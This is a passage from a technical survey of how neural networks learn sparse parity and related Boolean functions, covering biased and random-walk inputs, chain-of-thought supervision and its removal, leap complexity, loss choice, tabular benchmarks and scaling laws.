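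A strong bias lets the network find S easily, but if the network must later work on uniform inputs, it will be tested on patterns that were rare in training. With μ = 0.9 and k = 10, only about one training string in 16,000 has five or more −1s among the relevant bits, compared with 62% of uniform strings.

### Mixing easy inputs with uniform ones

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by mixing two kinds of input. Half of the strings are uniform. In the other half, the irrelevant bits are uniform, but the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. Each bit still has mean 0, so the distribution is unbiased in the sense above, but the relevant bits are correlated with one another.

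In this setup k is odd, so the label equals each relevant bit in the second half. Averaged over both halves, each relevant bit has correlation 1/2 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has correlation 0. Copying any relevant bit therefore gives 75% accuracy.

A network can do better by using this correlation to find S, then learning the parity from the uniform half. As in the later proof by Barak and colleagues, the first gradient step concentrates the weights of some hidden units on S, and further training combines these units into the zigzag function.

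The theorem allows k to grow as fast as n^(1/10), but its error bound is informative only when n is enormous. For width q, the bound includes the terms k⁸/√q and qk/√n. Ignoring constants, when k = 3 the first term is below 1 only if q exceeds 43 million, and the second is then below 1 only if n exceeds 10^16.

Fixed features benefit much less from the easy half. Copying one relevant bit gives a hinge loss of 1/2, because it is always right on the easy strings and no better than chance on the uniform ones. Daniely and Malach prove that for any fixed set of features there is some S for which a linear rule on those features cannot get a loss much below 1/2, unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in k.

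Because half of the training strings are uniform, a network with error ε on the mixture has an error of at most 2ε on uniform strings. In 2026, Medvedev and colleagues proposed a general framework for such cases, called positive distribution shift. The learner is tested on a distribution that is hard to learn from, but it trains on an easier one, chosen so that success there guarantees success on the original. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, describe the framework as a way to reconcile hardness theorems with the success of deep learning in practice. The hardness theorems for parity assume that the network is trained and tested on the same uniform distribution.

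A curriculum presents the easier distribution first and the harder one later. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) and Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that this can speed up the learning of parities. Biased inputs suit the first stage because they reveal S, the set of relevant bits. The network can then use uniform inputs to learn the patterns of those bits that were rare in the first stage.

### Random biases for every sparse function

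A particular bias can fail to make functions of k bits other than parity easy to learn. For example, under bias μ, the product of the rescaled signs (x_i − μ)/σ is as hard to learn as a parity is under uniform inputs.

Such failures are rare, because for almost every choice of biases, as mentioned earlier, a k-junta correlates with each of its relevant bits. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, bounded the chance that these correlations are too weak to use. They draw a separate mean μ_i for each position, uniformly between −η and η, and keep these means fixed throughout training. The Walsh coefficient on a relevant bit, computed in the basis of rescaled signs, is then a polynomial in the means. For a parity it is simply

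√(1 − μ_i²) · (the product of the other k − 1 relevant means)

A non-zero polynomial is rarely close to 0 at a random point. For a parity, the probability that the coefficient is below ε·η^(k−1) is at most of order ε^(1/k). This guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. When k = 3, making the bound on this probability ten times smaller means allowing for a coefficient 1,000 times smaller.

Once every relevant bit has a detectable coefficient, SGD can learn any function of k bits from about n² examples, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability over the random means. The proof trains the first layer for one step, using a loss based on the covariance between the output and the label, and then trains the output weights. The exponent 2 doesn't depend on k, but the constant factor grows as a power of 1/η, and that power increases with k. When η is small enough, the number of examples needed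 returns, in the worst case, to n^(k−1), the rate for uniform inputs.

Cornacchia and colleagues also trained a network with 512 ReLU units in the ordinary way, with all layers together, on a sum of three parities:

x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆

With uniform inputs, the error fell quickly at first because x₁ alone correlates with the target, but then it stalled. When the inputs had random means of magnitude up to 0.5, the error no longer stalled. Training time also grew more slowly with n than it did with uniform inputs, for n from 50 to 175.

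### Inputs that change one bit at a time

In a random walk on the hypercube, each string differs from the previous one in at most one sign. In the lazy version, each step flips a randomly chosen position with probability p and otherwise repeats the string. If the walk starts at a uniformly random string, every later string is also uniformly distributed, so a single example gives no more information about S than an independently drawn one. Two successive examples give more information than two independent ones, because the label changes exactly when a position in S is flipped.

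A learner could list the positions whose flips changed the label. For n = 50, k = 3 and p = 1/2, it takes 183 steps on average for all three relevant positions to flip, and in general it takes about n·log k steps. David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani proposed learning from random walks in 1990, and theorists have long known efficient algorithms for learning parities and juntas this way. It is less obvious whether gradient descent can exploit the walk without a procedure designed for such data.

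Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, proved in May 2026 that it can, if the loss compares successive examples. Write Δy for the change in the label from one example to the next and Δf for the change in the network's output. Their temporal-difference loss is

(α/2)·(Δy − Δf)² + ((1 − α)/2)·(y − f)²

With α = 0 this is half the ordinary square loss. With α = 1 the loss depends only on changes, so the network could be off by the same constant on every input without penalty. The proof uses α = 1 to find the relevant bits and then α = 0 to learn the function.

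All first-layer weights start at 0 and all units start active, so the initial output is constant and Δf is 0. The first gradient step then changes the weight on input i in proportion to the batch average of Δy·Δx_i. If bit i is irrelevant, this product is always 0, because a step that flips x_i leaves the label alone. If bit i is relevant, each flip of x_i contributes

Δy·Δx_i = (−2y)·(−2x_i) = 4·y·x_i

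which is 4 times the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs. For k ≥ 2 this is +4 or −4 equally often, so its average over the whole distribution is 0. But in a finite batch the positive and negative terms rarely cancel exactly. A large learning rate magnifies what is left, and the relevant weights end up at a random but substantial size while the irrelevant ones stay at 0. Random fluctuations usually obscure the signal in a gradient, but here only the relevant bits have any.

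After this step every unit has the same weights, so the network's output can depend only on a single weighted sum of the relevant bits. For some weights, strings with different labels have the same sum. With weights 1, 1 and 2, for instance, the strings (+1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1) both give 0. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that such coincidences are unlikely. The experimenter then draws new random biases, and SGD trains the output weights as the walk continues.

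For fixed k, the total number of examples grows linearly with n, up to logarithmic factors, and the result covers every k-junta. The constants are far from practical, though. For a failure probability of order ε and a squared error of δ, the second phase takes about n/(ε^18·δ³) steps, which is 10^21·n when ε and δ are both 0.1.

The same paper proves that large batches with an ordinary loss gain little from the walk. It considers gradient descent with clipped gradients and added Gaussian noise, and any convex loss that scores one example at a time. For a k-sparse parity, the accuracy after T steps is at most

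1/2 + (T·√M·A/(2σ)) · (1/C(n,k) + n/(pB))^(1/4)

M is the size of the network, A the clipping limit, σ the noise level and B the batch size. Apart from the term n/(pB), this bound resembles Abbe and Sandon's bound for independent examples. The walk needs about n/p steps to change most of a string, so B successive strings are equivalent to roughly pB/n independent ones. Averaging over a long stretch of the walk gives nearly the same gradient as averaging over uniform strings, and a loss computed separately on each example cannot use the order of the strings in any other way.

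This bound is weak for small k. With constant precision and a network whose size is proportional to n, it rules out learning in a linear number of steps only if k is at least 7 and the batches contain more than n^7 examples.

Experiments with small batches give different results. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network on a 5-sparse parity with n = 50, using one example per step. On independent uniform inputs, the network learned nothing with either the temporal-difference loss or the plain square loss. On random-walk inputs, it reached high accuracy with both, and the square loss sometimes worked better. The theory doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that with one example per step, the weights still reflect the previous string when the network trains on the next one, so training compares neighbouring strings even when the loss doesn't explicitly do so.

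### Labels for the intermediate steps

Another way to make parity easier is to leave the inputs uniform and add more labels. A 4-sparse parity on positions 1 to 4 splits into three products of two values:

z₁ = x₁x₂, z₂ = x₃x₄, y = z₁z₂

When k is a power of two, a binary tree splits any k-sparse parity into k − 1 products of two values each. If the training data includes the value of every product, the learner can search for one pair at a time. With n = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 candidate sets S, but at most 4,371 pairs to consider for each of the 31 products. However, whoever prepares the data must already know S.

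Wies, Levine and Shashua showed in 2022 that recurrent networks learn parities efficiently from such data. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the result to a one-layer transformer. A chain of thought is a sequence of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Here the steps are the values in the tree, and the model computes each new one as

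φ(weighted average of all earlier values)

The function φ is fixed, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, so φ((a + b)/2) = ab for any two signs a and b. The model only has to learn which two values to average at each step, giving each an attention weight of 1/2. These weights depend only on position.

At the start of training, the model gives all earlier values equal weight. The gradient for a step with true value z contains averages of the form E[z·a·b], where a and b are two earlier values. The product z·a·b is always 1 for the correct pair, while for every other pair it is a non-trivial parity and averages 0. Each gradient entry adds up about n such averages, so each must be accurate to within about 1/n, which takes slightly more than n² examples. A single gradient update is then enough to learn all the steps. The exponent stays at 2 even if k is proportional to n, because every step is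 a parity of only two values.

This theorem relies on teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. Without it, an untrained model computes later steps from wrong earlier ones, and the errors multiply. Kim and Suzuki prove that training still succeeds, in log₂ k updates, if a filter suppresses every step whose inputs are not yet informative. The filter tests this on extra unlabeled random strings. The model then learns the tree one level at a time. The loss still includes the true steps, so this version also depends on intermediate labels.

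One experiment compared four training methods on 64-bit inputs, with 100,000 examples and k up to 32. Training on the final label alone made no progress, even with more layers. Training on the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or a filter reduced the error on those steps, but the model never predicted the final label. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem. With the filter, the loss fell in visible stages as the model completed each level.

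The proven gap between training with and without intermediate steps is narrower than these results suggest. For k proportional to n and more than n^(11+ε) examples, by the theorem, gradient descent with worst-case gradient errors needs more than about n^(ε/4) updates without intermediate steps, compared with one update when the steps are included.

### Removing the written steps

A model trained this way must write out k − 1 values before it answers. Two papers from 2026 prove that training can gradually remove these steps until the model answers directly, which it could not have learned to do from the final labels alone.

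*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with log₂ k layers, each of which learns to compute one level of the tree. For k = 16, the first stage of training provides all the intermediate values. The second stage replaces the 8 values at the lowest level with zeros, the third also replaces the next 4, and the fourth replaces the last 2, so the model must then compute all of them internally. Each stage takes one gradient step on slightly more than n² fresh examples, and the final model answers in a single pass even when k is proportional to n.

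An untrained layer averages many random signs, gets a value near 0, and therefore outputs about −1 at every position, which would leave later layers with nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues prevent this with gates that let each layer write only to the positions for its own level. They also round the weights after every update so that later stages don't disturb layers that have finished learning. The gates and the attention mask follow the shape of the tree, so the architecture contains a good deal of information about the solution, though not which input bits are relevant.

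In their experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, the loss jumped whenever a level disappeared and soon fell back to nearly 0. The final model reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended almost entirely to the correct pairs.

Tsilivis and colleagues train a single-layer model with intermediate steps that they remove one at a time. Step t is the XOR of the first t relevant bits. The model takes a weighted sum of the bits and applies a fixed zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. When a model that can compute step t − 1 from the input must now compute step t, its old answer is wrong exactly when the new relevant bit is 1. The errors therefore show which bit is missing, and training adds it to the sum. After k stages, each using about n³ examples up to logarithmic factors, the model computes the whole parity directly and correctly for every input.

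Exact success depends on building in the zigzag. Tsilivis and colleagues ran experiments in which transformers had to learn this part too, using counters that add their inputs modulo a fixed number. With modulus 2, such a counter computes a running parity. Removing the steps often gave perfect accuracy on new inputs from the training distribution, but accuracy on inputs with unusual totals fell as more steps were removed. Models that still wrote out their steps hardly had this problem.

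The gradual order may not be necessary. In another experiment, the same researchers gave an ordinary two-layer ReLU network the partial parities as extra inputs, or hints, for n = 25 and k = 12 with 10% of the labels flipped. Training failed when all the hints were set to 0 from the start. It succeeded when more hints were set to 0 at each stage, and also when the network trained on a fixed mixture of examples from all the stages. Such a mixture is a positive distribution shift in the strict sense, because the network trains on one easier distribution that includes the hard inputs.

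### Reinforcement learning when worked examples are rare

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied training data in which only some examples include the steps. The task is to compute the parity of all 50 input bits, so the model doesn't have to find a hidden set, but predicting the label in one step is still hard. A fraction p of the training sequences are long and contain the running products x₁, x₁x₂ and so on up to the answer, while the rest give only the answer.

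They first trained transformers to predict the next token, as language models do. With p = 0.25, the model's most likely output was still no better than guessing after more than ten million sequences. It had in fact learned the long format perfectly. When the researchers sampled outputs at random, the model wrote a long and correct answer about 25% of the time and a short guess otherwise, which gives an accuracy of

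0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%

Always choosing the most likely token hides this ability. The most likely first token is x₁, because it begins every long sequence and half of the short ones. After x₁, continuing has relative weight p and stopping has relative weight (1 − p)/2, so the model stops too early unless p exceeds 1/3. The transformers' accuracy changed at about this value.

Reinforcement learning then rewards correct outputs and trains the model to produce more of them. Long outputs are always correct and short ones only half the time, so if the model learns from its own correct outputs, the proportion of long ones rises from p to

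p′ = p/(p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from a probability of 0.25, one round gives 0.4, which is above 1/3. Starting from 0.01, it takes six rounds to pass 1/3. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a few more examples, while the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. Several algorithms worked, although one that learns only from successes became unstable when it sampled very random outputs and checked only the final answer. Starting reinforcement learning too early could also fail, because the model hadn't yet learned the long format.

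Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a simpler model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step. Training takes polynomial time as long as p shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. Here the reward makes the model use a method it has already learned from the rare long examples, rather than helping it discover the parity.

If the model has not learned the steps, it may never receive a reward that is given only for complete solutions. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* tests this on a chain of 16 steps. At each step, the model chooses a free bit, then must write the parity of that bit, one input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses gets the whole chain right once in 65,536 attempts on average. After training on 1,024 worked examples, a one-billion-parameter language model had learned only the format, and ordinary reinforcement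 learning made no progress.

The method in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reveals most of a correct solution and trains the model to complete it. When only the last step is missing, a guess succeeds half the time. As the model improves, the method reveals less, at a separate pace for each example. The model learned the whole chain in under 700 iterations. This works partly for a reason similar to the random walk's. The model tries both values of the free bit after the same revealed steps, and the required parity changes with the bit, which shows that the bit is relevant.

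### When biased inputs hurt

Biased inputs and intermediate steps each make parity easier to learn, but *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) reports that combining them hurts learning. The paper uses the mixture of Daniely and Malach with an adjustable fraction ρ of uniform strings. In the remaining strings, all relevant bits are equal. The number of relevant bits is a power of two and proportional to n.

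The mixture helps direct training. With a constant ρ below 1, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in one gradient step from slightly more than n² examples, without any written steps, though its activation function is designed for the particular k. The same mixture harms Kim and Suzuki's training on written steps, which always fails at ρ = 0.

This is because the two methods need different information. The table shows the difference for k = 4 and S = {1, 2, 3, 4}, with z₁ = x₁x₂ as the first step and x₉ as an irrelevant bit. Each entry is the average of the product at the left of its row.

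| Product | ρ = 1 (uniform) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| label × relevant pair, y·x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| label × pair with an irrelevant bit, y·x₁x₉ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| step × its own pair, z₁·x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| step × another relevant pair, z₁·x₁x₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Direct training has to separate relevant bits from irrelevant ones. In the first two rows, uniform inputs give it no signal in these averages, and the signal grows as ρ falls. Training on steps has to find the two bits that belong to each step. The last two rows differ by ρ, so the correct pair is easiest to distinguish when the inputs are uniform. At ρ = 0, the biased inputs still reveal S, but all the relevant bits are equal, so every pair of them has the same product and the data don't show which pair belongs to which step. The model then combines the wrong bits and fails on uniform test strings.

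Yin and colleagues trained such a transformer on 128-bit inputs with k = 64, and its test loss generally rose as the share of uniform strings fell. They also flipped some of the step labels. In theory, flipping half of a single step's labels is enough to make training fail, because those labels then carry no information and the final answer depends on every step. For k = 64, that is 0.8% of all step labels.

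## Do the results on parity carry over to other Boolean functions and to real data?

A parity has a single term in its Walsh expansion. Every other function of a few bits is a multiple of one parity or a sum of several, and the parities of fewer bits in a sum can help a network learn those of more bits. Two functions of the same bits can therefore take very different amounts of training.

### Staircases and leaps

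Compare these two functions:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both functions depend on three bits and have degree 3, and a method with fixed features needs about n³ examples to learn either. But Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that a two-layer network can learn the second from a number of examples proportional to n, while no fixed multiple of n is enough for the first.

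The second function is easier because its terms build on one another. A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each contains at most one bit that hasn't appeared before. The leap extends this idea to functions without the property. Each ordering has a largest number of new bits added by a single term, and the leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. Functions with the merged-staircase property therefore have leap 1.

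| Function | Degree | New bits added by each term | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The leap of a k-sparse parity is k. The majority of three bits has leap 1 because it contains each bit as a separate term. The fourth function in the table is the sum of parities on which Cornacchia and colleagues saw training stall under uniform inputs.

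### How one term helps with the next

Consider one hidden unit with a smooth activation σ and output weight a. While the network's output is still close to 0, the population gradient of the square loss changes the unit's weight on input i at a rate proportional to

a · E[y · x_i · σ′(w·x)]

For small weights, σ′(w·x) is approximately c₁ + c₂(w·x) + ½c₃(w·x)², where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the first three derivatives of σ at 0. Suppose the weights on the relevant bits start at 0 and the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

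Multiplying the label by x₁ turns the term x₁ into 1, so the average is about c₁ and w₁ starts to grow at once. For w₂, multiplying by x₂ turns the term x₁x₂ into x₁, which contributes c₂w₁. This is 0 at first but increases with w₁. For w₃, the term x₁x₂x₃ becomes x₁x₂, which contributes c₃w₁w₂, so the gradient for w₃ depends on the growth of both earlier weights. After a short time t, the three weights are therefore proportional to t, t² and t⁴.

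If the label is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the leading contribution to the update of w₁ is c₃w₂w₃, and the other two weights follow the same pattern. Each weight's update depends on the other two weights, so if all three start at 0, none of them changes. In a real network they start at around 1/√n, which makes the signal about 1/n. Detecting a signal of that size takes about n² examples, which matches n^(k−1) for k = 3.

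The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lies in between. Its first weight, w₁, grows immediately, and the contributions to w₂ and w₃ are then c₃w₁w₃ and c₃w₁w₂. The growth of each of these two weights still depends on the other, but once w₁ is large, both can grow exponentially from small initial values, like the two relevant weights in Glasgow's analysis of XOR.

### What the theorems cover

The 2022 theorem applies to two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained with the square loss on fresh uniform examples. The function stays fixed as n grows, and the number of examples is proportional to n. The output is an average over many hidden units, and the training steps are small or the batches large, so that training follows a predictable path.

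Under these conditions, Abbe and colleagues prove that the merged-staircase property is necessary. Without it, the error stays above a fixed positive level for every learning-rate schedule and weight decay. As n grows, the starting weights shrink towards 0, and the network behaves more and more like the idealized one, whose relevant weights stay at 0.

The property is also nearly sufficient. For a plain staircase such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, training succeeds with any non-zero coefficients and a wide range of smooth activations. For other functions with leap 1, the proof covers almost every choice of coefficients but uses an unusual activation, (1 + z)^L with L = 2^(8P) for P relevant bits, which makes L about 17 million for three bits. The proof assumes that the first layer is trained before the second.

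The words "almost every" exclude some functions with symmetries. An example is

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

Exchanging x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged. In the idealized network, every unit therefore keeps equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and equal weights on x₃ and x₄. This makes the output equally correlated with x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. The network can't fit the target, because only x₁x₃ appears in it. Small changes to the coefficients can remove this kind of obstacle. In a simulation, training stalled on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ but succeeded when the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ were changed to 0.99 and 1.01.

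For larger leaps, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that online SGD needs about

n^max(L − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, where L is now the leap. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size, again for almost all coefficients and a fixed number of relevant bits. The next table applies it to three functions of degree 6, ignoring constants and logarithms.

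| Function | Leap | Examples with fixed features | Online SGD steps | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁶ | n⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n⁶ | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n⁶ | n | 100 |

Adding terms to the target makes it easier to learn. Fixed features get no such benefit, because their cost depends on the degree.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs instead of random signs. It covers special sums of nested products, in which each term contains all the inputs of the previous one plus at least two more. They also modified training, fitting the first layer before the second and adding an operation that keeps the first layer's weights from growing too large. For Boolean inputs they proved a lower bound of about n^L queries, but only for learners that request averages of the label times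 some function of the input. Online SGD uses one example at a time, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

They also conjecture that reusing examples reduces the number needed to about n^max(L/2, 1). For a 4-sparse parity, that would mean n² examples instead of n³.

### Plateaus in practice

Ordinary training follows the predicted pattern. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a 300-unit network together on the sum of four parities, which covered the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits, with n = 100. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group of bits. The network learned the first bit after roughly n steps, the next two groups of four after about n³ steps, and the last group of five after about n⁴ steps, or 100 million. By the same formula, a 14-sparse parity on its own would take n¹³ steps.

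These exponents come from a single input length, so they describe how long the plateaus lasted rather than how that time grows with n. An earlier experiment, from 2022, also used only n = 100. Training needed about 10,000 examples to get past a missing step of two bits and about 250,000 to get past one of three. In a five-layer network trained on the fourth function in the first table, the plateaus became more pronounced as n rose from 50 to 400. A two-layer network trained on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with n = 50 found all three bits in under 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

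The leap also applies to Gaussian inputs, where a single variable can be as hard to find as a product of three. For example, the polynomial z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z when z is Gaussian, and it has leap 3. With n = 500, training on this polynomial of one input got stuck on a plateau. The plateau disappeared when the researchers added the input itself to the target.

A network that has found the relevant inputs must still fit the function. When the inputs were Gaussian and the target was x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a two-layer network soon found the three inputs but had trouble fitting the function, and a deeper network did better. Fitting can be much harder when many inputs are relevant. For example, a function could contain each relevant bit as a separate term, plus a parity of half of them. Its leap would be 1, but the network would still have to fit a dense parity after finding the bits. The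 leap therefore describes how hard the search is when the number of relevant bits is small and fixed.

### When another loss helps

Most of these results use the square loss. Its gradient depends on the label only through averages of the form E[y·g(x)], so it can detect a set of bits only if the label correlates with their product. The gradient of the absolute loss |y − f(x)| contains the sign of y − f(x) instead. When the network's output f(x) is near 0, this is the sign of the label, which can correlate with products of bits that are uncorrelated with the label.

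Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, give this example:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

Every term has degree 3, so the leap is 3 and y is uncorrelated with any single bit. The next table groups the 16 settings of the four bits by the number of −1s.

| Number of −1s | Settings | Label y | Sign of y | Average of x₁ |
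|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The average of y·x₁ is (4 − 4 − 4 + 4)/16 = 0. But the average of sign(y)·x₁ is (1 − 2 − 2 + 1)/16 = −1/8, and by symmetry the average is the same for the other three relevant bits. So under the absolute loss, each relevant bit has its own signal, whose size doesn't depend on n.

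Joshi and colleagues turn this into a general rule. A set of bits is detectable under a loss if the loss's gradients contain some function of the label that correlates with the product of those bits. They define the leap as before, but with the detectable sets in place of the function's terms. They prove that for a fixed tolerance, a learner that queries gradients needs about n^L queries, where L is the leap for the chosen loss. In the example, this is about n³ for the square loss and n for the absolute loss. The absolute loss always does as well as unrestricted statistical queries. For a function of P bits, the gap between the two losses can be as large as a leap of P − 1 for the square loss and 1 for the absolute loss.

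The rule assumes worst-case errors and a learner that can request gradients of any model, whereas a real network is trained using only its own gradients at the weights it reaches. But Joshi and colleagues also show that, for two-layer networks on the hypercube, the loss-specific leap determines which functions online SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to n.

They also compare learners that adapt their queries to earlier answers with learners that fix all their queries in advance. Fixing the queries in advance is roughly like taking a single gradient step. For the staircase of degree 4 under the square loss, an adaptive learner needs about n queries and a non-adaptive one about n⁴. So the smaller terms help only if training takes several steps.

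Changing the loss doesn't help with parity, because its labels take only two values. Any function of the label is therefore a constant plus a multiple of y, as in the earlier split of a query into c(x) and y·g(x). The constant is uncorrelated with every non-trivial parity, so a different loss can rescale the signal but can't create a new one. Joshi and colleagues note that this holds for every task with two possible labels. The choice of loss can change the exponent for regression tasks but not for ordinary binary classification.

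### A test on tables of real data

The theory of the leap still assumes independent inputs from a known distribution. To see whether lessons from parity help with real data, Edelman and colleagues tested wide networks and sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks with numerical inputs, in areas such as finance, health care and physics. Grinsztajn and colleagues had assembled these tasks to study why neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data.

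Such tables resemble sparse parity in that each column has its own meaning, many columns are uninformative, and a small change in the inputs can abruptly change the correct label. Decision trees suit this kind of data because they split on one column at a time. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees.

Edelman and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers, mostly between 100 and 30,000 units wide, on the full training sets and on random samples as small as 0.1% of them. Wider networks almost always had lower test error, as in the parity experiments. Starting each unit with only two non-zero weights helped on some tasks, mainly when there was little data.

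The comparison with random forests is less favourable. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method's best version had the lower median test error.

| Training data used | Network better | Tie | Random forest better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 0 | 14 |

Many of the differences in error are small, such as 14.6% against 14.8%. The networks had their largest advantage on a forest-cover dataset with over 500,000 examples, where their error was 6.3% and the random forest's was 19.1%. With 1% of that data, the networks did worse, with 23.2% error against the random forest's 21.4%.

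The advice to use wide networks carried over well to the tables, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped. But neither gave networks an advantage over forests when data was scarce, where the parity results might have suggested the greatest benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that the tables contain parity-like rules, since width could help for other reasons. Edelman and colleagues call their results on tables preliminary.

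### Many parities and smooth scaling laws

Sparse parity has also served as a model of much larger neural networks. In these networks, the average loss often falls smoothly as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the length of training, a pattern called a scaling law. Yet individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for both facts and used many sparse parities at once to show that it can work.

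In the multitask version of the problem, the first part of the input indicates which of many subtasks applies. The rest is a uniform random string, and the label is the parity of its bits at a hidden set of positions specific to that subtask. The subtask frequencies follow a power law, so some subtasks are common and others rare.

The networks learned each parity suddenly, at its own scale of parameters, data or training. The mean loss combined many sudden drops in loss on individual parities and fell smoothly as a power law. Parity suits this demonstration because partly learning a subtask does not lower the loss, so each drop is sharp.

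The exponent depends on how learning one subtask affects the others. Let the i-th most common subtask have a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. If the network has learned the q most common subtasks, the others have a total frequency of about q^(1−α), and the remaining loss is proportional to this. Suppose first that the network learns all subtasks in parallel, and each needs a fixed number of its own examples. Subtask i then takes a time proportional to i^α, so q grows as T^(1/α) over T steps, and the loss falls as

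T^(−(α−1)/α)

If the network instead learns the subtasks one after another, each in the same amount of time, q is proportional to T and the loss falls faster, as T^(−(α−1)). For α = 2, training four times as long halves the loss in the parallel case and quarters it in the sequential case.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compared these two exponents with those measured in real networks trained on multitask parity with various settings of the Adam optimizer. With the best-performing settings, the measured exponents tended to fall between the two predictions. So neither prediction fully describes training even in this artificial problem, and the optimizer matters as well as the data.

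Multitask parity shows that sudden learning of separate skills can add up to a smooth curve. It is weaker evidence that this happens in language models, because the experimenter builds the main assumptions into the task. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) lists three: the skills are distinct, they can be ranked by how much they reduce the loss, and how often predictions use them follows a power law. Whether natural text has this structure has to be tested separately.

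### Is parity too hard to be representative?

The main objection to using parity as a stand-in for real tasks is that its difficulty depends on the label having exactly zero correlation with each relevant input. In real data, the label usually correlates with some of the relevant inputs individually, and the inputs are neither uniformly distributed nor independent.

A small departure from parity can make learning much faster. Suppose that 5% of the labels copy x₁ and the rest equal x₁x₂x₃. The label's correlation with x₁ is then 0.05. The parity's gradient signal is of order 1/n, or about 0.01 for n = 100 and 0.001 for n = 1,000, so the correlation with x₁ is likely to provide the stronger signal. Once the network has found x₁, only a leap of two bits remains, and the conjectured number of steps falls from about n² to about n.

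Cornacchia and colleagues' theorem on randomly biased bits supports the same conclusion, since it implies that exactly unbiased inputs are an exception among inputs with independent bits. A long plateau on uniform parity is poor evidence that a network would struggle with a natural function of the same number of inputs.

Defenders of parity can accept all this, because they use it as a worst case. Edelman and colleagues call it a "maximally hard toy problem", in the sense that its SQ dimension equals the number of candidate functions. A network that learns a sparse parity can't have relied on easy correlations, because there are none. If a wider network or another optimizer learns it faster, the change must have improved how features are found or used. On natural data, the same improvement might come from exploiting simple correlations more efficiently.

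Low-order correlations can also mislead a network, as the third bit did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of XOR. Natural data may contain many such shortcuts. A task without them can test whether a network can find the harder rule, but not whether it would prefer that rule to an easier one.

But the worst-case defence covers only one kind of difficulty. In sparse parity, each relevant feature is a single input coordinate. That is often true of a table, but Edelman and colleagues note that many networks operate on internal representations whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. If a unit starts with two non-zero weights, there is a fair chance that both fall on relevant columns of a table. Such weights give no similar advantage when each relevant feature is spread over hundreds of coordinates.
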